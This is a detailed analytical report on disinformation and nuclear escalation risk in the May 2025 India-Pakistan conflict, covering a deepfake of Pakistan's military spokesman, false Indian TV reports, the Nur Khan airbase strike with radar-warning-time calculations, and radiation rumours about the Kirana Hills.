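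Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traces the clip to a genuine press conference that Chaudhry gave on 27 December 2024. Its fact-checkers found the original by searching for still frames from the clip. In a shot 39 seconds into the fake, the same journalists sit in the same order, in the same clothes. Whoever made the fake had kept nearly all of the picture and replaced the voice. A detection tool therefore rated the audio 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated but the visuals only 3 per cent, and anyone who had tested only the images would probably have passed the video as genuine.

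For the BOOM fact-check *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, Chatterjee consulted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley. Farid's models flagged the voice as AI-generated. He also saw that the mouth did not match the sound properly, which suggested that someone had altered the lips to fit the new speech. Alam (2025), in *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?*, reports that the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian verification group, ran seven audio classifiers and that five of them flagged the voice as synthetic.

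The script contained signs of fakery that viewers could spot without software. The fake Chaudhry calls the fighting "Operation Sindoor", India's name for its campaign, and speaks of a "Pahalgam axis", although Pahalgam was the site of the April killings, not a front in the war. The Pakistani site Soch Fact Check judged the voice a poor match and found no such briefing on state television or the military's channels. Most Indian viewers could not have noticed the mismatch. An editor at BOOM explained in The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* that Indian viewers rarely hear Pakistani leaders, partly because many Pakistani news channels are unavailable in India.

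The fake and the corrections overlapped:

- **8 May:** The clip spreads on X, Facebook and WhatsApp. News18 Bangla broadcasts part of it, and the Times of India reports that Pakistan has admitted the losses. The Statesman and the Free Press Journal run the story too. An account on X that follows military news warns the same day that the clip looks altered, and The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* calls it a deepfake.
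- **9 May, 1:15 p.m. Indian time:** BOOM publishes its fact-check, with Farid's analysis.
- **9 May, 5 p.m.:** The Indian site NewsMeter publishes Alam's.
- **Afterwards:** News18 Bangla, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal take their reports down. The Times of India rewrites its headline and text, though the old headline survives in the web address.

The News Minute reports that the clip first appeared on the night of 7 May and reached prime-time television debates before anyone debunked it. The posts that fact-checkers cite date from 8 May, so the later date is better supported. The Express Tribune and The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India* correctly identified the clip as fake, but both said the underlying footage came from a briefing on 8 May. The matching journalists make it almost certain that the footage dates from December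 2024.

The most-viewed post of the clip that ISD found had 824,800 views by 14 May, and the next had 365,000. Both came from verified accounts and neither had a Community Note. View counts are weak evidence of how many people watched to the end or believed what they heard. The leading post had only 1,300 likes, while a deepfake of President Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" had slightly fewer views and ten times as many likes. X labelled every identical copy of the Trump clip as manipulated media, perhaps because Trump is much better known than Chaudhry. The X figures also leave out people who saw or heard the false admission on WhatsApp, on television or in a newspaper.

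The fake was plausible because unverified reports already said that India had shot down two Pakistani jets, and an admission from Pakistan's own spokesman would have confirmed them. Two months later, a similar fake showed General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff, admitting the loss of seven jets. Chowdhury (2025), in *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan Admitting 7 Jet Losses To Pakistan*, found that an AI-made segment had been inserted into one of his real speeches. Chauhan had already admitted losses by then, but had not given a number.

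### Karachi "destroyed" and Islamabad "captured"

At about 11 p.m. Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X claimed that all of Karachi's port was in ashes. According to ISD, the post drew 2 million views in four days. Other accounts added pictures, including images of the Philadelphia plane crash and stock photographs of the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant. At least ten Indian news channels reported that India had attacked the port. CSOH found that ABP News and several other outlets had illustrated the story with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill, and that Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's government, had shared it.

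On 9 May the port's own X account announced "heavy damage" from an Indian strike, although India had not attacked the port. The port later blamed a hacker. For a few hours, anyone who checked with the port could have found a false confirmation, and a system that gave extra weight to official accounts would have rated the story as more likely to be true.

ISD's analysts think the channels picked up the story from social media. But according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars*, the Washington Post heard that news anchors received "leaks" from WhatsApp groups connected to the government and aired them without checking, while retired officers appearing as commentators made the stories sound credible. Both explanations could be true, and a study of public posts could not have detected the WhatsApp leaks.

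Zee News and News18 India were among the outlets that falsely reported a coup in Pakistan, the arrest of the army chief, Asim Munir, and the Indian capture of Islamabad. The Post's list also includes a report that Pakistan's prime minister had surrendered. Aaj Tak, one of India's largest Hindi news channels, presented footage of Israel's 2023 strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Bahawalpur. Two days later it presented a 2021 video of Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as Indian gunners stopping a Pakistani attack on Jaisalmer. The second broadcast was particularly unhelpful to India because Pakistan was denying its drone attacks at the time.

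The clearest documented harm was to a family in Poonch, on the Indian side of the Line of Control. Pakistani shelling killed Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a teacher at a religious school, on 7 May. Several Indian channels showed his photograph and called him a terrorist whom Indian forces had killed. The local police quickly denied the claim, and on 28 June a court ordered them to open a criminal case against News18 and Zee News.

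An unnamed Indian security official told the Post that spreading misinformation had been a deliberate tactic that backfired. One anonymous source is not enough to establish that this was government policy, but some influencers openly encouraged misinformation. The Jaipur Dialogues, an account with more than 460,000 followers, told people to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", and to bury news that harmed India. Late on 12 May, it was one of several large accounts that posted near-identical claims of a radiation leak in Pakistan at around the same time.

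Pakistani officials and media also spread false or unproven stories. Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025) describes reports by the state news agency that Pakistani jets had destroyed an Indian S-400 system. The agency also carried the Amritsar missile story. Many accounts claimed that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh, and illustrated the claim with AI-made pictures. Officials on both sides later said she had not been captured.

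Pakistan's information minister, Atta Tarar, said early on 8 May that Indian posts on the Line of Control had raised white flags. Pakistan released a date-stamped video as proof. According to Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025), Indian users tried to discredit it with pictures from a different video. Those pictures don't show whether the original was genuine, and Tarar's claim remains unconfirmed.

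### Did any of it reach decision-makers?

After the conflict, General Chauhan said that the armed forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering false news. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan 2026), a paper for SIPRI, cites a Times of India report of 1 June 2025 for the figure. It is unclear whose time Chauhan meant or how anyone had measured it, and such a round number is probably an estimate. If press officers did most of the work, it may not have slowed the people watching radar screens or choosing targets. The figure is evidence that false news distracted the forces, but not that it deceived them, since people who spend time rebutting a story have usually recognised that it is false.

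Wilfred Wan draws a much stronger conclusion, writing that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", with a direct nuclear confrontation possible. As evidence, he cites Chauhan's remarks and an article in The Diplomat about the sensational media coverage. As Wan presents them, neither describes a commander or minister acting on a fake.

Wan also gives AI too much of the blame for television's false reports of victories and captured territory. He writes that artificially generated content drove them, but the channels illustrated their stories about Karachi, Bahawalpur and Jaisalmer with old photographs and footage. The Chaudhry video supports his argument better, because it was AI-made and several newsrooms believed it. A few lines later, he warns more cautiously that similar campaigns could "more successfully" hide the realities of the battlefield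 in future, which implies that those of May 2025 did not fully succeed.

Later reports have overstated other warnings. Joyojeet Pal, who studies social media and politics at the University of Michigan, told the Guardian that the misinformation "had the power to push two nuclear armed countries closer to war". His university reported the interview under the headline *Misinformation campaign brought India and Pakistan closer to war* (Hindi, 2025), which presents as fact an effect that Pal had described only as possible.

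Sameer Patil, of the Observer Research Foundation in Mumbai, takes the opposite view. In *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan’s Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he writes that hostilities in cyberspace "did not contribute to the military escalation". He includes disinformation in these hostilities, but much of his evidence is about hacking, such as an Indian state agency's count of 1.5 million attempted cyberattacks, 150 of them successful. He asserts that there was no effect without trying to demonstrate it. He also portrays Pakistan as the main source of disinformation and India as restrained, which is hard to reconcile with the Digital Rights Foundation's data or with the false television reports he himself criticises. He does think that deepfakes could help trigger a future crisis.

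Nobody has documented an order by either government that was based on a fake, so Patil's conclusion fits the public evidence better than Wan's. But records of that week's decisions are mostly secret, and an official who had acted on a fake would have good reason to hide it. Rijiju's post shows that a false report reached a minister, but not that he raised the story with colleagues or that anyone planning operations took it seriously.

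Leaders could also check many of the stories much more easily than viewers could. Both governments knew that India's navy had not destroyed Karachi's port, and Munir knew that he had not been arrested. India would have found it harder to rule out a coup in Pakistan or to judge what Pakistan's generals intended.

In the deepfake, Chaudhry appeared to admit the loss of two jets, say that Pakistan wanted stability and peace, and urge its "counterparts" to choose dialogue. The video was potentially dangerous because an Indian official who believed it might have thought Pakistan was looking for a way out of the conflict, a day before the real Chaudhry promised retaliation. There is no sign that any official did believe it, and the real briefings were easy to find.

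Indian media had been falsely reporting for a day and a half that Karachi's port was in ruins by the time of the unconfirmed hotline call of 10 May about an attack on the port. No source links the call to those reports, and the Indian drone attacks that Pakistan had reported in Karachi on 8 May gave its officers a better reason to worry.

False stories could also have affected leaders through public opinion. CSOH's researchers argue that the stories inflamed nationalism and pushed leaders towards more rigid positions. This is plausible, but they do not identify a decision that changed as a result, and the stories could have had the opposite effect. In 2019 unproven claims of success made it easier for both governments to stop. Indians who believed that their navy had destroyed Karachi's port might have demanded further attacks or felt that Pakistan had been punished enough.

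## The strike on Nur Khan airbase

India struck Nur Khan airbase, in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, shortly after 2 a.m. on 10 May 2025. Ahmad Subhan, a retired government employee who lives nearby, put the first explosion at 2:09, a time he remembered because he was about to make a phone call. A second came while he and his family were trying to work out what had happened. Shah, Shahzad and colleagues reported for Reuters that there were at least two missile strikes as well as drone attacks, citing Subhan and two Pakistani security officials.

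Clary's paper for the Stimson Center puts the strike at about 2:30. Subhan's earlier time is probably more accurate, because Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif has said that the army chief, Asim Munir, phoned him at around 2:30 to say missiles had already hit the base. It is also only 24 minutes after Pakistan's false report about Amritsar, which slightly strengthens the case that Pakistan had misread signs of the coming attack.

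Both governments agree that India hit the base. The disputes are over what India was targeting and whether Pakistan could have mistaken the attack for a nuclear one.

### The weapons and the damage

The weapon used at Nur Khan is less certain than most accounts suggest. Sharif said ballistic missiles had hit the base, but his adviser Rana Sanaullah later said it was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. A Pakistani official and an Indian source told Reuters that some of the strikes on 10 May used BrahMos, but Shah and colleagues do not say it was used at Nur Khan. Sood lists five precision weapons for all of that night's strikes: the BrahMos, the European SCALP cruise missile, Crystal Maze, Hammer and Spice 2000.

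The weapon was most likely a BrahMos. But Sharif may not simply have misspoken when he called it a ballistic missile. Crystal Maze is a rocket, and a rocket that climbs steeply and then falls on its target could look like a ballistic missile on radar. He or Munir may also have used the word "ballistic" loosely. The difference matters because India's ballistic missiles include its main nuclear weapons, so Sharif, who chairs Pakistan's National Command Authority (NCA), was describing a more alarming class of weapon than his own adviser did.

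One of the Pakistani officials, who visited the base the next day, said the attack had taken out two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling plane, which was in the air at the time. Few outsiders could check this on the ground. According to The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US*, troops immediately sealed off the area to the public and the press.

Satellite images settled the question of damage much faster than they had at Balakot. A comparison of pictures from 25 April and 10 May showed damage to the base, according to Rediff's *Indian Strike Damaged Nur Khan Base, Admits Pakistan's Foreign Minister* (2025). India had kept its best images secret in 2019, but this time it released pictures of nine of the eleven sites it said it had struck. A government document from the Press Information Bureau mentions Nur Khan among the targets whose damage officials showed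 at briefings.

Analysts identified two damaged "special-purpose trucks" in early images. On 25 May, the imagery analyst Damien Symon posted a newer image showing that the entire complex near the point of impact was gone. *Op-Sindoor*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, presented this as proof of wider damage than anyone had presumed. Symon wrote more cautiously that the complex "has now been demolished" and that the strike "possibly" had a broader effect.

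If the buildings were still standing in the early images, as his comment implies, the missiles did not flatten them, and Pakistani engineers most likely pulled them down afterwards. The blast may have cracked the walls beyond repair, which would support Symon's suggestion, or the engineers may have wanted to rebuild the site differently. Software that compared only the first and last images would have counted the whole cleared area as strike damage.

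Kristensen and colleagues report that after the conflict Pakistan's air force and the military's engineering service issued contracts for repairs at several bases, including Nur Khan. A military is unlikely to pay for repairs to an undamaged base, though the contracts do not establish how bad the damage was. Jeffrey Lewis, who had examined the Balakot images in 2019, told the Washington Post that the bases India struck had "suffered some damage, but not of the sort that would disable them".

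### What Pakistan has admitted

Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, announced the strikes on Nur Khan and two other bases a little over an hour after they began. Within days the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the attack on Nur Khan, so close to the capital, "left us with no option but to retaliate". At a public ceremony on 16 May, Prime Minister Sharif described Munir's telephone call.

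Indian media nevertheless treated Dar's remarks at a press briefing on 27 December 2025 as a new and embarrassing confession. Dar said that India had "made the mistake" of attacking Nur Khan in the early hours of 10 May. He also said that India had sent at least 80 drones in 36 hours, that Pakistan had stopped 79, and that the other had damaged a military installation and injured personnel. Rediff combined the two statements and reported that he had admitted damage and injuries at Nur Khan.

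Dar was probably talking about two different events. His drone figures fit the attacks of 8 and 9 May, before the strike on Nur Khan. By 9 May Pakistani state media were already claiming that Pakistan had shot down 77 drones, and the army had acknowledged four wounded soldiers and some damaged equipment from the previous morning. In the remarks Rediff quotes, Dar confirmed an attack on Nur Khan but did not clearly say what it had damaged. Sharif had confirmed at least that much seven months earlier.

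Dar also said in the briefing that Pakistan's civil and military leaders had met on the night of 9 May and "authorised" certain decisions. If they authorised an attack on India then, the strike on Nur Khan cannot have been the reason for it, contrary to what Dar told Reuters in May. They might instead have approved a plan to use only if India struck again. Dar's account is consistent with both possibilities. India maintains that Pakistan's attacks came first.

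### The base and its neighbours

Nur Khan is one of the Pakistani military's main transport hubs and the home of the tankers that refuel its fighters in flight. According to IANS, the base houses C-130 transport planes, Il-78 tankers, Saab Erieye radar aircraft, drones and the planes that carry the country's leaders. Without the tankers, Pakistani fighters could not stay in the air as long. The radar aircraft detect low-flying attackers far earlier than ground radar can, so losing them would give Pakistan less warning of an attack.

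None of this makes Nur Khan a nuclear base. The one small reason for doubt is that Kristensen and colleagues place JF-17 fighters there in one sentence of their paper, and Sood writes that Pakistan is moving its air-delivered nuclear role to the JF-17. But the other descriptions of Nur Khan mention no fighters, so the sentence may be a mistake. Even if it is correct, a JF-17 squadron would not necessarily have a nuclear mission.

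The area around the base is more sensitive than the base itself. Pakistan's army headquarters is beside the base, according to The Week, and Islamabad is less than 10 kilometres away. Reuters puts the offices of the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which manages the nuclear arsenal, just over a mile from the base. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) also singles out the army and SPD headquarters in explaining why the strike worried American officials.

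Nur Khan is part of Chaklala, a large military cantonment that also contains the SPD, and Indian officials often call the airbase "Chaklala". An Indian statement about hitting a command centre "at Chaklala" could therefore refer to an air force building, but someone who knows the area might take it as a claim to have hit the nuclear headquarters. A program that sorted reports by place name could easily treat the two as the same target.

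### Was the target a command centre?

On 11 May, the day after the ceasefire, a senior Indian officer told reporters that India had struck an "operation command center" at Nur Khan. In August, Air Chief Marshal A.P. Singh claimed that his force had been able to "get at least two command and control centres, like Murid and Chaklala", according to Public TV. India attacked Murid, another airbase, on the same night as Nur Khan. In October, Singh again said that India had hit command centres at two places, according to The Statesman's *IAF Chief*.

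Indian analysts have built on these statements. Air Power Asia's *IAF Set the New Narrative, Hitting Major Military Targets Deep Across Pakistan* (2026) lists Chaklala among the sites where India hit command centres, radars, weapon stores and technical buildings. Vinayak Bhat, the retired colonel who thought bombs might have pierced the roof at Balakot, goes further. Writing for the Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), an Indian think tank, he classes the Chaklala target as hardened and deeply buried. He cites Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, India's chief of air operations, for the view that it was an air defence command centre. Bhat himself strongly feels that Pakistan used it for wider command, communications and intelligence work.

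These accounts all depend on the Indian air force, so having several of them adds little evidence. The official version has stayed consistent, which counts slightly in its favour, especially after the shifting stories about Balakot. The choice of aim point is better evidence. India cratered runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan and hit large hangars at three other bases, but at Nur Khan analysts first noticed damage to two specialised vehicles beside a small complex. Militaries often mount radios, radar equipment or generators on such trucks. If India had only wanted to stop flights from Nur Khan, the runway would have been a more obvious target.

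India probably aimed at something it believed to be a command post, but the public images do not establish that it was one. Bhat's claim about a buried bunker is harder to accept, because the visible damage is to trucks and roofs, and a satellite could not have seen damage to rooms far below ground. Bhat (2025), in *Op Sindoor*, also claims that the hits on Nur Khan and Murid left Pakistan's air force unable to launch any operations. But by 5 a.m., less than three hours after the first explosion, Pakistan had announced its own attacks on Indian bases, and Lewis's assessment of the damage does not support Bhat's claim either.

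The Indian version also makes the strike more alarming than the Pakistani one, in which it damaged only two roofs and a hangar. The centre that directs air defence presumably also helps Pakistan's leaders identify what is flying towards them, including anything that might carry a nuclear warhead. If India destroyed such a centre, it damaged part of the system that Pakistan would need to recognise a nuclear attack, even if India was thinking only of the next conventional raid. This problem is called entanglement, and it would exist at Nur Khan even if the SPD were in another city.

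### What Pakistan might have concluded

Sood treats the strike as an ordinary military one. He describes the base, at Chaklala, as one of nine airfields that India hit, from Skardu in the north to Jacobabad in the south. The base's role supports this view, since transport planes, tankers and radar aircraft are normal targets in an air campaign. The pattern of the attack also supports it, since India hit Nur Khan in the same first wave as Rafiqui, Rahim Yar Khan and Sukkur, which have no nuclear headquarters beside them.

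But Bharti singled out Nur Khan. He told reporters on 11 May that India's leaders had decided it "was time to convey some message to our adversary", by striking "where it would hurt". After naming the base he paused and added, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad." India evidently wanted Pakistan to notice how close the missiles had come to the capital. However, Bharti's remark was about the city, and he did not mention the SPD.

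The idea that the strike threatened Pakistan's nuclear command comes mainly from a former American official quoted anonymously by the New York Times (reproduced in Onmanorama, 2025). The official said that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command, and that the strike "could have been interpreted as a warning that India could do just that". This describes how Pakistan might have understood the strike, not what India intended. Retellings have made the claim stronger. The Week presented the source as a serving "US official" and wrote, in its own voice, that the strike "served as a warning" of the damage India could do, partly because the SPD was nearby.

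The official's point holds even if India intended no such warning. If India could hit a chosen building at Nur Khan, it could hit one a mile away. Such an attack could leave nobody to order the use of Pakistan's nuclear warheads or hold them back, even though the arsenal would survive. The New York Times reported, according to The Tribune, that the warheads are presumed to be spread across the country. A government that feared losing its command might give local commanders more authority in advance, which would raise the risk of unauthorised or mistaken use.

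Clary told Shah and colleagues that Pakistan may have perceived the strike as more dangerous than India intended. He rejected the conclusion that the two countries had shown they could fight without going nuclear, comparing it to surviving one round of Russian roulette and deciding to play another. In his paper for the Stimson Center, he is fairly reassuring about India's purpose. He writes that hitting a base within a few kilometres of a nuclear-related site is different from trying to hit that site, and that India was still "several doors away from the nuclear one". He thinks there is too little evidence to say whether Pakistan saw the strike that way.

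The only direct evidence he cites of Pakistani fear is an NDTV report that Indian intelligence had intercepted communications after the strikes suggesting that Pakistan was worried about further attacks on its command and control systems. This report needs caution because it came through Indian media and made the strikes look effective. Dar told Reuters that international alarm was overblown, that "there was no such concern" and that Pakistan was "a responsible nation", but a foreign minister would be likely to say this whether or not the generals had been frightened.

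Pakistan's published red lines would not have given India much guidance. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, recall four that Khalid Kidwai, then head of the SPD, described to visiting Italian scientists in January 2002. Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India:

- took a large part of its territory;
- destroyed a large part of its land or air forces;
- strangled its economy; or
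- destabilised it politically or stirred up large-scale internal subversion.

Twelve days before the strike, Pakistan's defence minister gave a simpler threshold, a direct threat to the country's existence. Damage to a few buildings on one airbase fell far short of any of these thresholds. But Kidwai's list does not mention an attack on the nuclear command or near it. An Indian planner who had checked the target against every public statement still would not have known how the SPD would react to explosions a mile from its offices.

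Clary's view fits this evidence best. India chose a military target and valued its closeness to the capital, and there is no public sign that it meant to threaten the SPD. But a strike there was almost certain to make Pakistan's nuclear managers think about their own safety. That could have led to inadvertent escalation, though no public evidence shows that Pakistan changed the readiness of its nuclear weapons because of the strike.

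### "30 or 45 seconds"

Sanaullah said in a television interview that after India fired the BrahMos that hit Nur Khan, Pakistan's military "had just 30 or 45 seconds to assess whether it was nuclear-armed". He warned that a misjudgement could have led to a retaliatory strike and perhaps a full nuclear conflict. Outlook India's *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike* quotes him but wrongly ties the strike to the operation of 7 May.

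The time he gave is physically reasonable for a missile flying very low. A ground radar cannot see through the Earth, so a low missile stays hidden behind the planet's curve until it is close. The distance from a point at height *h* to the horizon is roughly √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which lets a radar see a little farther, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth's radius is a third larger, or about 8,500 kilometres. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12√*h*. Adding the horizon distance of the radar to that of the missile gives the range at which one can first see the other:

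distance = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For an antenna 20 metres above the ground and a missile at 15 metres, the sum is 4.12 × (4.47 + 3.87), or about 34 kilometres. At 950 metres per second, close to the BrahMos's advertised top speed, the missile covers that distance in 36 seconds. Changing the heights changes the answer a great deal:

| Radar | Missile height | First visible at | Time to impact at 950 m/s |
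|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m antenna | 15 m | 34 km | 36 seconds |
| 20 m antenna | 100 m | 60 km | 63 seconds |
| 20 m antenna | 12,000 m | 470 km | about 8 minutes |
| Aircraft at 8,000 m | 15 m | 384 km | nearly 7 minutes |

These are upper limits for each case. Hills would block the view, and a radar may lack the power to detect a small missile at the horizon. The crew would also lose time while the radar established a track, which takes more than one look at the missile. A radar that turns once every ten seconds would get only three or four looks in 36 seconds.

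Sanaullah's figure is therefore consistent with a single radar beside the target and a missile flying low, but it may not fit the whole flight. Bhat plotted India's targets and estimated that the missiles flew 350 to 500 kilometres. A BrahMos burns much more fuel in the thick air near the ground, so over such a distance it would normally cruise high and descend near the end. Radars closer to the border, or an airborne Erieye, might then have detected it several minutes before impact. It is not publicly known whether any did, or whether their crews warned Rawalpindi.

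The rest of Sanaullah's claim is much weaker, because radar could not have shown whether the warhead was nuclear, which he says the military had to find out. Radar measures where an object is, how fast it is moving and how strongly it reflects radio waves. From this, a good operator, or software trained on earlier flights, might identify a BrahMos. But the warhead is inside the missile, and a nuclear warhead of suitable size and weight would not change the track. Eight minutes of perfect tracking would not answer the question any better than 36 seconds. Pakistan believes that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. India says that it carries a conventional one, but Pakistan had no way to check this while the missile was in flight.

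The radar track would not have revealed the exact target either. At 950 metres per second, a missile covers the mile between Nur Khan and the SPD in less than two seconds. From 34 kilometres away, the two sites are at most about three degrees apart, and a cruise missile can turn. People in the SPD's offices could have been sure they were not the target only after the missile hit something else.

Pakistani officers had other grounds for thinking the attack was conventional. Debris found in Pakistan indicates that India had already used BrahMos missiles with conventional warheads on 7 May. India had spent three days attacking with conventional weapons and had publicly described each round as limited. It also had a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, though Pakistani officers did not entirely trust it. After the first missile exploded at Nur Khan without a nuclear blast, the second was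 less worrying.

No one needed to decide on retaliation before the missile landed. By Sharif's account, Munir called him after the impact, so Sharif, who chaired the NCA, cannot have been weighing a nuclear response during the flight. If Pakistan still keeps its warheads in separate parts, it could not have fired one in 45 seconds. Yusuf and Zeb describe both countries' nuclear forces as "recessed", meaning that each would need several preparatory steps before it could use a weapon. They find no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any of the crises they studied. They also note that after the Balakot raid, in which India used aircraft that Pakistan believed could deliver nuclear weapons, Pakistan's leaders waited for daylight to find out what had happened.

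Yusuf and Zeb's account fits the physical evidence better than Sanaullah's, although Yusuf is a former Pakistani national security adviser and both have an interest in presenting Pakistan as careful. In those 36 seconds, the people at the base could have sounded an alarm, taken cover or tried to shoot the missile down. The nuclear danger was more likely to come afterwards, if Pakistan's leaders had concluded from the explosions that the SPD was the next target and started to assemble or disperse weapons. They would have had minutes or hours to decide, and would have needed to know India's intentions, which they could not have learned from radar.

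### The BrahMos that strayed into Pakistan in 2022

On 9 March 2022, in peacetime, India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. Pakistan watched it arrive without knowing why it had been fired. The missile came down near Mian Channu, a town in Punjab, and killed no one. Bhat writes that it reportedly took off from Ambala, in northern India, and turned sharply on the way. He estimates that it travelled about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, an average of about 550 metres per second.

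That was six times as long as the 36 seconds in the low-flying case, and it counts only the part of the flight inside Pakistan. Pakistan's military said at the time that the missile flew at about 40,000 feet, or 12,000 metres. At that height, a ground radar could in principle have seen it from 470 kilometres away, well before it crossed the border. The extra minutes would have helped a crew track it and warn people, but could not have shown them what it carried. Pakistan let it land and did not fire back.

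That restraint was easier than it would have been in May 2025. The two countries were not fighting that evening, and one missile heading for a small town looked more like a mistake than the start of a war. If the same accident had happened on the night of 9 May 2025 and the missile had turned towards Rawalpindi, the radar track might have been identical, but Pakistan would have had almost no reason to suspect an accident.

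India said publicly two days after the launch that a technical malfunction had caused it, and later dismissed three officers. But the Center for International Strategic Studies, a Pakistani think tank, claimed in a 2024 report cited by Bhat that the launch had been a deliberate test. The missile's path alone could not settle the dispute, since a test and a misfire could follow the same course.

Under a pact signed in October 2005, India and Pakistan must give each other at least three days' notice before test-firing a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. This helps each side tell tests from attacks, but the pact does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. When a Pakistani radar crew detects an unannounced Indian ballistic missile, it can at least rule out a properly notified test. An unannounced cruise missile could still be a test, because India may test one without telling Pakistan.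 Extending the pact to cruise missiles would remove that uncertainty in peacetime, but it would not have prevented the 2022 accident, and India would not have given notice of the missiles it fired at Nur Khan.

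## The reported strike on Kirana Hills and the radiation rumours

India struck Mushaf airbase at Sargodha, in central Punjab, on 10 May 2025. Like Nur Khan, which India hit the same day, Mushaf is near a sensitive site. The Kirana Hills, where Pakistan may store nuclear weapons, are about 8 kilometres south-east of the base. Within days, social media users were claiming that India had hit the weapons store, that radiation was leaking from it and that the United States had sent an aircraft to measure the leak. There was almost certainly no leak, but it is less clear whether any Indian weapon landed on the hills.

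### What is in the hills

In the 1980s Pakistan used the hills for *cold tests* of its bomb design. In a cold test, engineers fire a bomb's conventional explosives around a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction, such as natural uranium, and measure how evenly the blast squeezes it. The test causes no nuclear explosion but can leave some uranium behind. Anyone who found uranium there today would have to rule out these tests as the source before attributing it to an Indian strike.

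There is less public evidence about what the hills hold now. Alt News describes them as a suspected major nuclear storage site, and Business Today (2025) mentions reinforced caves for warheads. The tunnels would be a sensible place to store warheads because they are near an airbase whose F-16s may have had a nuclear role, but Pakistan does not disclose where it keeps its warheads.

### How the rumour grew

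The rumour seems to have started with video. Republic World's *India Targeted Pakistani Air and Missile Bases Linked to Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* (2026) reports that footage of bombing in the Kirana Hills surfaced during the fighting, but does not say who filmed it or from where. Smoke near the hills would be weak evidence of a strike on them, because the airbase was close by and its smoke could have seemed to rise from the hills when filmed from the far side.

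The EurAsian Times, a defence news site, reported that claims of a hit on a nuclear store followed satellite images of damage at the airbase. People were therefore citing damage at the airbase as evidence of a strike on a different site. Some then used the supposed strike to explain the ceasefire, arguing that Pakistan had sought American help because it feared more attacks on its nuclear sites.

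The story of the American aircraft appeared on 11 May. Late on 12 May, several large accounts posted near-identical claims of a radiation leak, and a forged Pakistani notice "confirming" one followed on 13 May. That day a reporter asked the US State Department whether it had sent a team to Pakistan because of the reported leaks. The spokesman, Thomas Pigott, neither confirmed nor denied this, saying he had "nothing to preview on that at this time".

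### The American aircraft

The post of 11 May identified the aircraft as N111SZ, with the transponder code A03192, and called it a US Department of Energy nuclear emergency plane. The department does have such planes. The Nevada National Security Site's *Aerial Measuring System aircraft features specialized radiation detection systems* explains that they measure contamination after an accident and also record normal radiation levels before major public events. A genuine US survey flight would therefore not have proved a leak.

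This aircraft had probably belonged to Pakistan for years. *Aircraft N111SZ Data*, an entry in an online aircraft database, lists a King Air built in 1991 whose registration to the Energy Department ended on 29 July 2011. Open-source researchers said the Pakistani army had received it in 2010. On the day of the original post, one of them replied with a 2015 photograph that he said showed the plane in army service, numbered 045.

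Tracking websites use the code broadcast by an aircraft's transponder to look up its registration and owner. If the Pakistani army had kept the plane's old American code, a website with an outdated list would have shown the plane as American. The EurAsian Times could not confirm this explanation, or even that the plane had landed in Pakistan. But under the rival explanation, the Energy Department sent a plane that had left its register almost fourteen years earlier, although it had unveiled three newer ones for the job in December 2019.

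The post gave a tail number, a transponder code and an owner. All three could have come from one radio signal, because the code is enough to look up the other two, so the post may have been less well supported than it looked.

Users also shared photographs that supposedly showed Energy Department staff near the hills. Newschecker's *Old Photos of Kazakhstan Nuclear Site Falsely Circulated As Pakistan’s Kirana Hills* traces them to Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site.

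### The forged notice

The notice of 13 May was headed "Radiological Safety Bulletin" and appeared to come from Pakistan's climate change ministry. One post containing it drew more than 453,800 views, according to Soch Fact Check. The Indian site OpIndia said the notice fuelled speculation about a strike on a nuclear site, but admitted that it "could well be fake".

A ministry spokesman confirmed that the document was fake, according to BOOM. Its supposed issuer, the "National Radiological Safety Division", does not exist. Soch Fact Check found that the star in the government emblem had eight points instead of five, and suspected that AI had produced the document because so many words were garbled. The document gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours" and the radioactive material as "Indium 192", probably a mistake for iridium-192, which a scientist told Alt News is used to treat cancer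 and find structural damage.

Even if the notice had been genuine, it would not have shown that India hit the Kirana Hills. It described a leak on 11 May at an industrial site in northern Pakistan, but the hills are in central Punjab, and India struck Sargodha on 10 May. Warheads also do not contain iridium-192, so a damaged one would not release it.

The notice did not fit the reported illnesses either. The widely viewed post claimed that civilians had severe nausea and were vomiting. The garbled text of the notice seems to give a dose rate of 0.05 millisieverts an hour. Radiation usually causes vomiting only after a dose of roughly 1,000 millisieverts in a short time, and at that rate a person would need far longer than two days to receive it:

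1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20,000 hours, or more than two years

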